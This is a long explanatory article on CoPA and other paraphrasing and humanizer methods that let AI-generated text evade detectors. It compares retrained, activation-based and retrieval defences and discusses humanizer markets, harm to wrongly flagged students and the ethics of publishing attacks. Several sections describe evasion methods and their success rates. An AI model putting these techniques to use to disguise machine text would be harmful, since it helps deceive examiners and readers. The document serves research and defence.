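| Share flagged | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
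|---|---|---|
| Unaltered machine articles | 66.67% | 99.78% |
| CoPA rewrites | 22.67% | 78.00% |

Fang and colleagues tried several training mixtures and reported the best result, which came from a mixture in which half of the machine texts were CoPA rewrites. The retrained detector still missed about one rewrite in five. They call the experiment preliminary and conclude that retraining reduces the threat "to some extent".

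### What the experiment leaves open

The jump on unaltered articles suggests that the original classifier was out of date. OpenAI had trained it on text from GPT-2, and the new data included text from GPT-3.5. Some of the improvement on CoPA's rewrites could have the same cause. A classifier retrained only on unaltered GPT-3.5 articles would show how much the rewrites contributed, but there are no results for one.

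The retrained classifier may also have learned to rely on tone. CoPA's rewrites are casual, so if the 5,000 human texts were ordinary news articles, tone alone would separate many of the rewrites from them. Such a classifier would flag casual messages written by people, and a test on human news articles wouldn't reveal the problem.

The experiment covers one detector and one collection of texts, with the same attack in training and testing. Fang and colleagues had two other human-styled prompts, including an academic one that cut the original classifier's detection rate to 5%, but they did not test the retrained classifier on rewrites made with either. We therefore don't know whether an attacker could evade it just by switching prompts.

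### How training on rewritten text works

Developers take labelled human and machine texts, run some of the machine texts through a rewriting tool, and train a classifier on the whole set, with the rewritten texts still labelled "machine". Features that rewriting removes don't help the classifier recognise the rewritten texts, so training gives more weight to features that survive.

*RADAR* describes an early version, from 2023, in which the rewriting tool also improves during training:

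1. A language model continues the openings of 160,000 human web documents, which gives one machine text for each human text.
2. A paraphrasing model rewrites the machine texts. The detector estimates how likely each rewrite is to be human, and training adjusts the paraphraser to raise that estimate.
3. Training then adjusts the detector to separate the human texts from both the original machine texts and the paraphrases. Each machine example counts for less than each human one, because there are twice as many of them.
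4. The second and third steps repeat until the detector's AUROC on a separate set of texts stops improving.

On paraphrases by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not used to train RADAR, the detector's AUROC was 31.64% higher than that of the best existing detector in the comparison.

It has done badly in later tests. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) tested it on student essays. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 52% of the human-written essays. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human essays, it caught only 3% of unaltered AI essays. Training against a paraphraser in 2023 evidently did not prepare it for the newer models that wrote these essays.

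### Training on the output of humanizers

Masrour and colleagues work for Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector. They examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, including DIPPER, and sorted them into three tiers by quality. Some of the worst tools inserted invented citations or strings of question marks. GPT-4o chose the humanized text over the original 26% of the time for the best tier and 3% for the worst.

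They then trained a classifier, also called DAMAGE, with humanized text from the best tier. This text made up only 0.68% of the training data, and they repeated it 18 times to give it more weight. They also humanized some human-written documents and kept the "human" label on those, so the classifier could not use traces of a humanizer alone to tell AI text from human text. Fang and colleagues could have reduced the casual tone problem similarly, by having CoPA rewrite some of the human articles.

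The table compares DAMAGE with a baseline, a similar classifier trained without humanized text, and with three other detectors.

| Student essays | Human essays flagged, default threshold | Humanized AI essays caught, default threshold | Humanized AI essays caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMAGE | 3.4% | 97% | 98% |
| Baseline | 0.3% | 73% | 96% |
| GPTZero | 1.5% | 35% | 60% |
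| Binoculars | 5.4% | 30% | 28% |
| RADAR | 52% | 79% | 5% |

At the default threshold, training on humanized text raised detection from 73% to 97% but increased false positives more than twelvefold. When the thresholds were set so that the classifiers trained with and without humanized text each flagged 5% of human essays, the gain was less than three percentage points. Most of the improvement at the default threshold therefore came from the classifier giving higher scores to text in general, including human text.

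This also means that most of the humanized essays still scored higher on the baseline than 95% of the human essays, although many fell below the default cut-off. *Detecting the Machine* describes a similar pattern, in which heavy rewriting by a small model moved AI texts into the uncertain region around the cut-off but not clearly into the range of human texts. A defender can catch many such texts without retraining by lowering the cut-off, if the extra false positives are acceptable.

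Adding more kinds of humanized text has a similar drawback. When Masrour and colleagues trained on all three tiers, the detection rate at the default threshold rose from 97% to 99%, but the false-positive rate rose from 3.5% to 6%. Leaving out the humanized human documents barely changed either rate. These false-positive rates are for ordinary human essays, so they don't measure how often DAMAGE flags a person's own essay after a humanizer has reworded it.

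Masrour and colleagues also attacked their own detector, DAMAGE. They collected humanized essays that it had missed and trained GPT-4o to paraphrase in the same way. DAMAGE still caught 93.2% of the resulting model's output at its default threshold, and all of it at a 5% false-positive rate. They suggest that the underlying model leaves patterns that this kind of training cannot erase. However, they tried only one round of attack, and a determined outsider could have continued for longer.

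### Commercial detectors and a humanizer

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, which first appeared in August 2025, Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors independently of the companies that sell them. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had each of four language models write a matching set. They also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. The ranges below cover the kinds of writing and, for AI text, the source models.

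| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed | Humanized AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2% | 0–4% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 1–51% | 15–95% |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold to each kind of writing, using the same texts they tested. The figures for humanized text appear to rely on those thresholds too. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1–3% of the AI ones, depending on the source model. At the same threshold, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

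Some detectors cannot meet a very strict limit on false positives and still catch AI text. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, presumably because it gave those passages almost the highest possible score. Jabarian and Imas had to raise the threshold so far to bring the false-positive rate below 0.5% that GPTZero missed every AI passage. Under the same limit, Pangram missed less than 0.5% of them.

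The RoBERTa classifier, like the one in CoPA's main experiments, is an open model trained on GPT-2 text. Its AUROC on passages from these newer models ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, so evading it is little evidence that a method would evade a current commercial classifier.

StealthGPT may also be easier to catch than CoPA. In one example, it added a recommendation from "The Council of Mayo Clinic in 2017" to a short text that hadn't mentioned any such council. Jabarian and Imas expect the arms race between detectors, language models and humanizers to continue, and they recommend regular public audits of detectors.

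### Experienced readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave five frequent users of language models five sets of 60 articles, half of them written by humans. One set included GPT-4o articles that had been paraphrased, and another included o1-Pro articles that the researchers had humanized with a detailed prompt. The users' majority vote was right about every article in both sets. It misjudged only one of the 300 articles, which o1-Pro had written without any evasion technique.

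| AI articles caught, out of 30 | Paraphrased GPT-4o | Humanized o1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five readers | 30 | 30 |
| Pangram | 30 | 27 |
| GPTZero | 30 | 14 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 17 | 7 |
| Binoculars | 18 | 2 |

Paraphrasing seems to have made the machine style more obvious to readers. When they correctly identified GPT-4o's articles as AI-written, they mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 70% of their explanations for the plain articles and 88% for the paraphrased ones. A detector that depends on exact word probabilities can lose its signal in a paraphrase even when readers notice more signs of AI writing than in the original.

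The individual readers were less reliable than the vote. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and caught none of the 30 humanized articles. CoPA's casual prompt might exploit the same assumption. Another reader flagged 30% of the human articles in one set as AI. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than guessing, on average catching 57% of AI articles and flagging 52% of human ones.

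Using five readers is also expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, or $10 per vote. Pangram charged Jabarian and Imas an average of about two cents per passage. A large university could use a panel to review a disputed essay, but not to screen every submission.

### Imitating an author's style

These results are encouraging, but in the study by Ameen and colleagues, imitating a named author lowered the median score from QuillBot's detector to 0%. Of the 699 AI-generated answers that had originally scored at least 50%, 71% scored below 10% after rewriting.

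However, the detector was already weak before any rewriting. It scored 269 of the 991 original answers below 20%, so it would have missed more than a quarter of them. Ameen and colleagues also did not measure whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

Better detectors also have trouble with text that imitates an author's style. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, as available in June 2026, on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote some passages from a basic request and others in the style of a particular author.

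| Detector | Human text flagged | Basic request, missed | Imitation, missed | Imitation of scientific writing, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss. Counting it as a detection would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate for imitation from 10% to 6%. The rate also depends on the source model. For example, Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini.

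QuillBot's detector was best at recognising imitations of explanatory prose, whereas Epoch AI's three detectors were worst at recognising scientific writing and missed only 1–5% of the fiction. A style that evades one detector may therefore fail against another, which makes evasion harder for someone who doesn't know which detector will be used.

### Reading a model's activations

A detector can also use a language model's activations as it processes a text, which contain more information than the word probabilities it outputs. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) builds such a detector on GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, without changing the model's parameters.

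A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. SV-Detect averages these lists over the whole text to get one list, a, for each layer. In the simplest version, the developers find each layer's direction, v, by subtracting the average list for human texts from the average for AI texts and scaling the result to length 1. A new text's score at that layer is

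s = (a · v) / |a|,

where a · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The score is highest when a points in the same direction as v. A simple classifier then combines the scores from all the layers into a probability that the text is machine-written.

This resembles the direction Anand and colleagues found between base models and assistants, but here the model reads text that other models wrote. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva found that their directions partly matched recognisable features of vocabulary and style, but also captured differences those features did not explain.

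SV-Detect was tested on kinds of attack missing from its training data, unlike the classifier that Fang and colleagues retrained. The benchmark had four kinds: prompting, paraphrasing, small changes to the text, and mixing human and machine writing. After training on one kind, SV-Detect had an average F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on each of the others. F1 combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. A detector that caught 95 of 100 machine texts and flagged five of 100 human ones would score 95, but five false accusations per 100 human texts could be too many for some uses.

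The source models in that benchmark were also old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. On a second benchmark, SV-Detect did best on text that models wrote directly, with an AUROC of about 0.98, but another detector did better on polished and rewritten text. CoPA's output is rewritten text, so SV-Detect's advantage on directly written text may not carry over to it.

### Searching a provider's records

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that compares texts by meaning instead of style. A company that runs a language model would store everything the model writes. To check a text, the company would convert it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and search the stored outputs for a close match. If the similarity exceeded a threshold, the company would attribute the text to its model.

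A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it should still match the original. Searching for such matches in a collection of 15 million stored texts caught 97.3% of DIPPER's paraphrases of texts based on books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia, at a 1% false-positive rate.

Retrieval would probably find many of CoPA's rewrites too, because about nine in ten passed the P-SP check for similar meaning, but nobody seems to have tested this. An attacker could avoid a match by changing the meaning more, but that would make the rewrite less useful.

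Only the company that runs a model can keep such a record, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out, and storing users' texts raises privacy concerns. The survey cites a finding that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce retrieval accuracy by 75%, though it is unclear whether the search fails to recognise text with the same meaning or the paraphrasing has changed the meaning.

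A person who generates the original with an open model on their own computer leaves no record to search. Retrieval could also lead to false accusations. If someone asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in their own essay, the provider will store a text that closely matches that essay.

### When the attacker changes the prompt

Once an attack is public, defenders can prepare for it. Fang and colleagues planned to release CoPA's code, which would let a detection company generate thousands of rewrites with different prompts and models. Retraining can work well against known methods. For example, Galat and Rizoiu's imitations of human writing almost never fooled detectors retrained on earlier evasion attempts.

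An attacker can change a prompt much faster than a company can collect examples and retrain a classifier. Ren and colleagues had an AI agent refine a prompt against Pangram, and the resulting prompt got most scientific abstracts past the detector. Pangram's developers had already published their work on training against humanizers, so experience with earlier evasion methods did not fully protect the detector from a new prompt.

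How long a new prompt keeps working against detectors depends on how much of the rewriting model's style remains in the text. If Qwen's casual and academic rewrites share stylistic patterns, training a detector on the casual ones should also help it catch the academic ones. Masrour and colleagues' attack on their own detector gives some support for this, as do SV-Detect's results on unfamiliar attacks. However, CoPA's contrast might remove some of those patterns. To test this directly, researchers could train a detector on rewrites from one CoPA prompt and test it on rewrites from another, then repeat the experiment with a different rewriting model.

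There may also be a limit that retraining cannot overcome. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that as machine text becomes more like human writing, even the best possible detector gets closer to guessing. Other researchers have replied that detection remains possible unless the two are identical. Both arguments can be right, because a small difference takes a lot of text to detect. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of human sentences and 12% of machine ones. A detector using only that clue would need about 2,600 sentences to keep both kinds of error at 5%, far more than an essay contains. Krishna and colleagues point out that the argument about guessing does not apply to retrieval, which searches for a copy of the text, however human it looks.

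On current evidence, retraining detectors works well against rewrites that resemble the training examples, but a new prompt can still get past them for a time. This delay matters most when a decision is immediate, as with a product review or a social media post. A university that keeps its students' essays can check them again with a later detector, which may catch rewrites that the earlier one missed.

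## Why is the method presented as an attack, and who is affected?

CoPA changes only how a text is worded, and the same arithmetic could make an assistant's emails less stiff. Fang and colleagues call it an attack because they follow red-teaming, a computer security practice in which researchers test a defence by trying to break it.

### Testing a defence by attacking it

A detector's accuracy on ordinary AI text does not show how well it works when somebody rewords the text to evade it, so red-teamers test this by acting as that person. This is why Fang and colleagues describe a "malicious paraphrase attacker" who wants a lower score from the detector, and why their results tables list the detectors as defences. They present DIPPER as an earlier test of the same kind.

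The CoPA paper presents the method as a way to audit detectors and to make the public more aware of how easily current detectors fail. It invites developers of open detectors to test their systems with CoPA, and offers its retraining experiment as a first step towards a defence.

The attack framing also affected how the researchers developed the method, since they used detector scores to choose prompts and compare it with other methods. Researchers who wanted assistants to write better would have started with what readers prefer.

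In *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, Zheng (2026) built a rewriting model with adjustable strength to find out how much a detector's verdict depends on style. In one test on 50 long Chinese documents, the target AI score was 30% and the average was 30.5%. Fang and colleagues hope that such results will lead to stronger detectors, in line with the usual assumption in red-teaming that the defence is worth strengthening. Zheng is less sure of this and doubts that a score so easy to steer should count in judging a student's work.

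### Should researchers publish the code?

Fang and colleagues link to CoPA's code in their abstract and say they will release their data too. The strongest argument for releasing both is that developers cannot train a detector on rewrites they don't have. Fang and colleagues retrained a classifier on CoPA's rewrites, while Masrour and colleagues relied on the output of commercial humanizers. Commercial tools are a poor substitute for open code because researchers have to pay for every text and cannot see when a company changes its product.

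Publishing the method also helps buyers, such as universities, check advertised accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram advertised 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, and GPTZero 99.76% accuracy with 0.08% false positives. Neither figure measures how the detector performs on text that a student has deliberately disguised.

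CoPA needs no training, so anyone who can run a suitable open model can use it immediately, while detector companies take longer to respond. In software security, researchers often warn a company about a flaw privately and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. That works badly here because many detectors share the weakness and no single update would remove it. In the meantime, teachers and editors are harmed, and they have no say in when researchers publish.

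Fang and colleagues' ethical statement does not fully answer this objection. They say they do not expect CoPA to become a powerful tool for adversaries, but elsewhere they recommend it as a practical attack that avoids the expense of training a paraphraser. The same features make it convenient for both auditors and people who want to hide their use of AI.

A compromise would be to publish the results and a large set of rewrites but give the code only to detector developers and researchers. The rewrites alone would be enough for a first round of retraining detectors. But the method's central formula fits on one line, so withholding the code would mainly stop people who cannot program.

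CoPA's release probably adds little to the harm that commercial humanizers already do, since those work in a web browser and CoPA's best-tested version needs a very large model. That could change if a company built CoPA into a cheap product. Nobody seems to have measured whether published attacks help evaders more than they help detector companies.

### Which harms have evidence behind them?

Fang and colleagues name plagiarism and misinformation as the misuses that detectors are meant to prevent. Fake product reviews are another common example. The evidence is much better for cheating in education than for misinformation or fake reviews.

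Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. According to the Miami Herald, about two-thirds had used AI for classwork, and 9% of those users, or about 6% of all the students, said they had used it to cheat. People tend to under-report cheating, and the survey is old for this subject. AI use was 80% in Chirikov's unpublished data for 2026, but the new survey did not ask about cheating.

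Students have the opportunity to cheat with AI. In November 2026, England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, a sector body, published research based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) reports that this research found students can complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with AI, sometimes in minutes. Neither source shows how many of the students who cheat also disguise the text.

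On misinformation, Fang and colleagues cite other technical papers and describe no cases. People could use a rewriting method to spread false stories or post fake reviews, but there is little sign that detectors currently hinder them. A false story can spread among readers who never run it through a detector. Evasion would matter more on a website that automatically removes reviews with high AI scores.

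Scientific publishing is a less familiar case. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* describes a study of 18,989 abstracts by Fırat Mıhcı, who founded a humanizer company. In computational linguistics, words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 after late 2022, while in mathematics they barely changed. Mıhcı argues that humanized text is entering the scientific record unnoticed. The word counts can't show this, because a good humanizer would remove those words. They do suggest that AI has influenced the wording of many papers, and that a detector trained on older writing may flag authors who have only picked up the new vocabulary.

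### The market for humanizers

Selling tools that help AI text evade detectors is an established business. Wang and colleagues describe monthly leaderboards that compare 11 to 14 of these tools, known as humanizers, and *Triospect* lists 16. Undetectable AI, one of the best known, claimed more than 22 million users in March 2026 and promises a refund if a detector flags its output. Karr and colleagues recorded the user figure and the refund terms, which are the company's own. The users may not all be students, and some may not use the humanizer, since the company also advertises a detector.

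Other firms offer tools for both detection and evasion. According to Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), Grammarly sells professors a tool that looks for misconduct in a document's version history, while its app lets students generate text, humanize it and replace phrases a detector might flag. The company tells students to use these features responsibly and cite them. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Grammarly's parent company, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

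Many honest students also pay $10 to $20 a month for premium humanizers because detectors sometimes flag legitimate work. Sales of humanizers are therefore a poor measure of cheating.

The conflict of interest is sharpest in China, where some universities set a maximum AI score for theses. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that more than a dozen had recently set limits between 15% and 40%. Students who exceed the limit risk delayed graduation or expulsion. Two companies, Chongqing VIP and PaperPass, sell both AI detection and rewriting to lower the score. They are paid for the test, and a high score gives the student a reason to pay them again for rewriting. The report does not show that either company inflates its scores, but students have no easy way to check.

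Paying for a rewrite does not guarantee that a thesis will pass. China Daily (2025) described a woman who paid 3,000 yuan (about $420) to cut her thesis's score from 70% to the required 20%. Her university's detector then gave it 60%, and she could not reach the seller. Rewriting can also damage the text. One student told Rest of World that a service had changed "semiconductor" to "0.5 conductor".

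*Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) reports that in Hong Kong, some vendors on shopping sites sell only AI-detection scores. For a few dollars, they run a student's essay through the same restricted software that the student's university uses. Students then edit the essay and pay for another test until the score looks safe. This in effect gives them access to the detector they need to evade, whereas CoPA is designed for attackers without that access. Moorhouse and Jia cannot say how large this market is.

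They are more troubled by its effect on learning. Students have begun to treat revision as a way to lower their AI-detection score, and some add grammatical mistakes on purpose.

Detection companies have responded with products that target humanizers. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, added a feature in 2025 to identify humanized text. THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025) quotes Turnitin's concern that students are moving from using AI to "actively concealing it". Sellers have also adapted to teachers who check a document's edit history. Programs called autotypers type out a finished AI text slowly, with invented typos and corrections, so that the history looks like a person's work.

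### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

A student wrongly accused of using AI can lose a grade or a degree. The Young Reporter's *AI detection tools spark false plagiarism fears among university students* describes a nursing student in Hong Kong who failed a course in 2025 after software flagged his project. He said the work was his own, but he lost his appeal and had to repeat the course. An outsider cannot tell whether he was right. Such cases are hard to settle because an AI score, unlike a match with a copied source, gives neither side anything to inspect.

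People writing in a second language may face a higher risk. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by native speakers. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, explains that second-language writers tend to use shorter sentences, less varied vocabulary and fewer idioms. A detector that looks for predictable wording can mistake this for machine writing.

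The 61% figure still appears in debates, but it comes from 91 essays and from detectors that are more than three years old. It doesn't measure how today's commercial detectors treat second-language writers. A much larger study, *Style as a Confound* (2026), compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English editing. Some of its 13 detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores, and others gave them higher ones. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only seven detectors. Paying an editor could therefore reduce or increase a second-language writer's risk of being accused of using AI, depending on which detector the university uses.

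HEPI also cites four case summaries about students accused of misconduct with AI, which the student complaints adjudicator for England and Wales published in July 2025. Three involved international or second-language students, and the adjudicator wholly or partly upheld three of the four complaints. Four published examples cannot show how often universities get such decisions wrong, but they show that some of the harm reaches formal proceedings.

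A student whom Rest of World calls Xiaobing had used chatbots only to polish a few paragraphs of her thesis, but a detector attributed half of it to AI. Rewriting sentences and reworking the argument did not bring the score below 50%. A change in punctuation that made her sentences ramble did lower it. She graduated with a thesis that was worse written but had an official AI score of 2%.

### Light editing and humanized text

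Karr and colleagues compared polishing a text with AI to having AI write it. They collected 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013–2015, before ChatGPT, and the rest from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each. The first was polished using only the abstract, the second was polished using the full article as well, and the third was a new abstract written from the article alone. The researchers scored all the texts with Pangram and GPTZero, then ran them through Undetectable AI and scored them again.

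| Share flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 0% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| Improved by AI from the abstract alone | 64% | 80% | 38% | 49% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97% | 97% | 84% | 85% |
| All three AI versions after humanizing | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues' table supports the claim that the risk of punishment falls on people who don't disguise their text, and honest writers are more likely to be among them. Their own conclusion is broader: honest AI editing carries a greater risk of punishment than evasion with a humanizer. Before humanizing, both detectors flagged fully AI-written abstracts more often than edited ones, as a university would want. After humanizing, the detectors missed nearly all the abstracts and flagged less than 4% of the edited ones, so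 an honest author could have avoided detection by using the humanizer too.

The editing was also heavier than the word "light" suggests. Gemini's instructions were to make at least some changes so that the abstract sounded better and more human, not just to correct its grammar. Pangram flagged most of the text produced by this plain request for human style, which fits the weak results of the plain request in CoPA's tests.

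The recent originals are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 27% of those in theology but only 2% of those in chemistry, which Karr and colleagues take as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. However, neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science. If formal prose in those fields were enough to trigger a flag, the detectors should have flagged some of these too. The recent authors may have used AI without saying so, or picked up its vocabulary. The detectors may also recognise older human writing more easily because their developers trained them on it.

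The two detectors agreed much less after the text was humanized. For the recent abstracts, the rank correlation between their scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relationship, fell from 0.74 to 0.19. This is partly because almost every humanized text scored close to zero, so small, meaningless differences decided the order. Still, the drop means a university cannot use a second detector to confirm a suspicion about humanized text.

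How well a detector works evidently depends on the humanizer, since Pangram detected nearly all of StealthGPT's output in Jabarian and Imas's tests. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, and humanizing lengthened the abstracts from an average of 180 words to 229. An author who submitted a humanized abstract might evade the detector but mislead readers about the research.

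### Style tool or means of evasion?

Many people want AI text to sound less like AI for reasons unrelated to cheating. Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers* predicts that people will use humanizers for emails, and Dong and colleagues used the same kind of contrast as CoPA to adapt a model's style. Anand and colleagues studied the assistant style partly to reduce it. If developers succeed in this, assistants will produce text that is harder to detect even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

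A student who runs a chatbot's essay through a humanizing tool wants to mislead the examiner. Another student may run their own essay through the same tool because they fear a false accusation. Intent matters morally, but a detector cannot measure it, because the finished text can be identical in both cases. The University of Kentucky's guidance similarly warns that a score lacks the context to show how a student used AI.

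Context and disclosure are easier to establish. The recipient of a routine email usually doesn't care who chose the words, but an examiner is trying to assess the person who submitted them. Someone who says that AI wrote and restyled a text has little to gain from evading a detector, although they may still want better prose. A useful test is therefore whether the writer could tell the reader what they did and still get the benefit they hoped for.

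University rules largely follow this principle, and they can cover humanizers without naming them. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* policy treats unacknowledged AI content in assessed work as misconduct unless the assignment allows it. Queen Mary University of London's rule also covers text altered by AI, and its Students' Union's *Using AI at Queen Mary* gives paraphrasing with AI as an example. Undisclosed humanizing would break that rule even if the student had written the original.

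Disclosing AI use does not make it acceptable everywhere. The *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* at Athenaeum, a small US college, allows AI tools to suggest specific edits but forbids students to have them rephrase whole sentences or paragraphs, which is what a humanizer does.

Some universities have stopped relying on AI detectors to prove misconduct. The University of Glasgow does not use them and tells staff never to base a misconduct investigation on one. Cal Poly's *Rationales for Updates to Academic Integrity Policy* calls detector results insufficient without other evidence. The law firm Steptoe, drawing on recent US court cases, advises universities to let accused students challenge a detector's reliability. These policies protect people whom a detector wrongly flags and reduce the benefit of evading one.

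Laws on paid cheating mostly predate humanizers. Since 1976, California has prohibited people from preparing or selling written work for pay if they know, or should know, that a student will submit it for academic credit. A humanizer advertised to students could arguably fall under such a law, while one sold for business emails would have a stronger defence. In England, the researcher Veale has called for the law against essay mills to cover cooperation by AI companies. Under the proposal in Times Higher Education's *Call to force AI firms to help universities catch essay cheats*, universities could securely send exam questions to an AI company, which would store its model's answers in a bank that plagiarism software could search. Like the retrieval defence of Krishna and colleagues, this would look for matching content rather than style.
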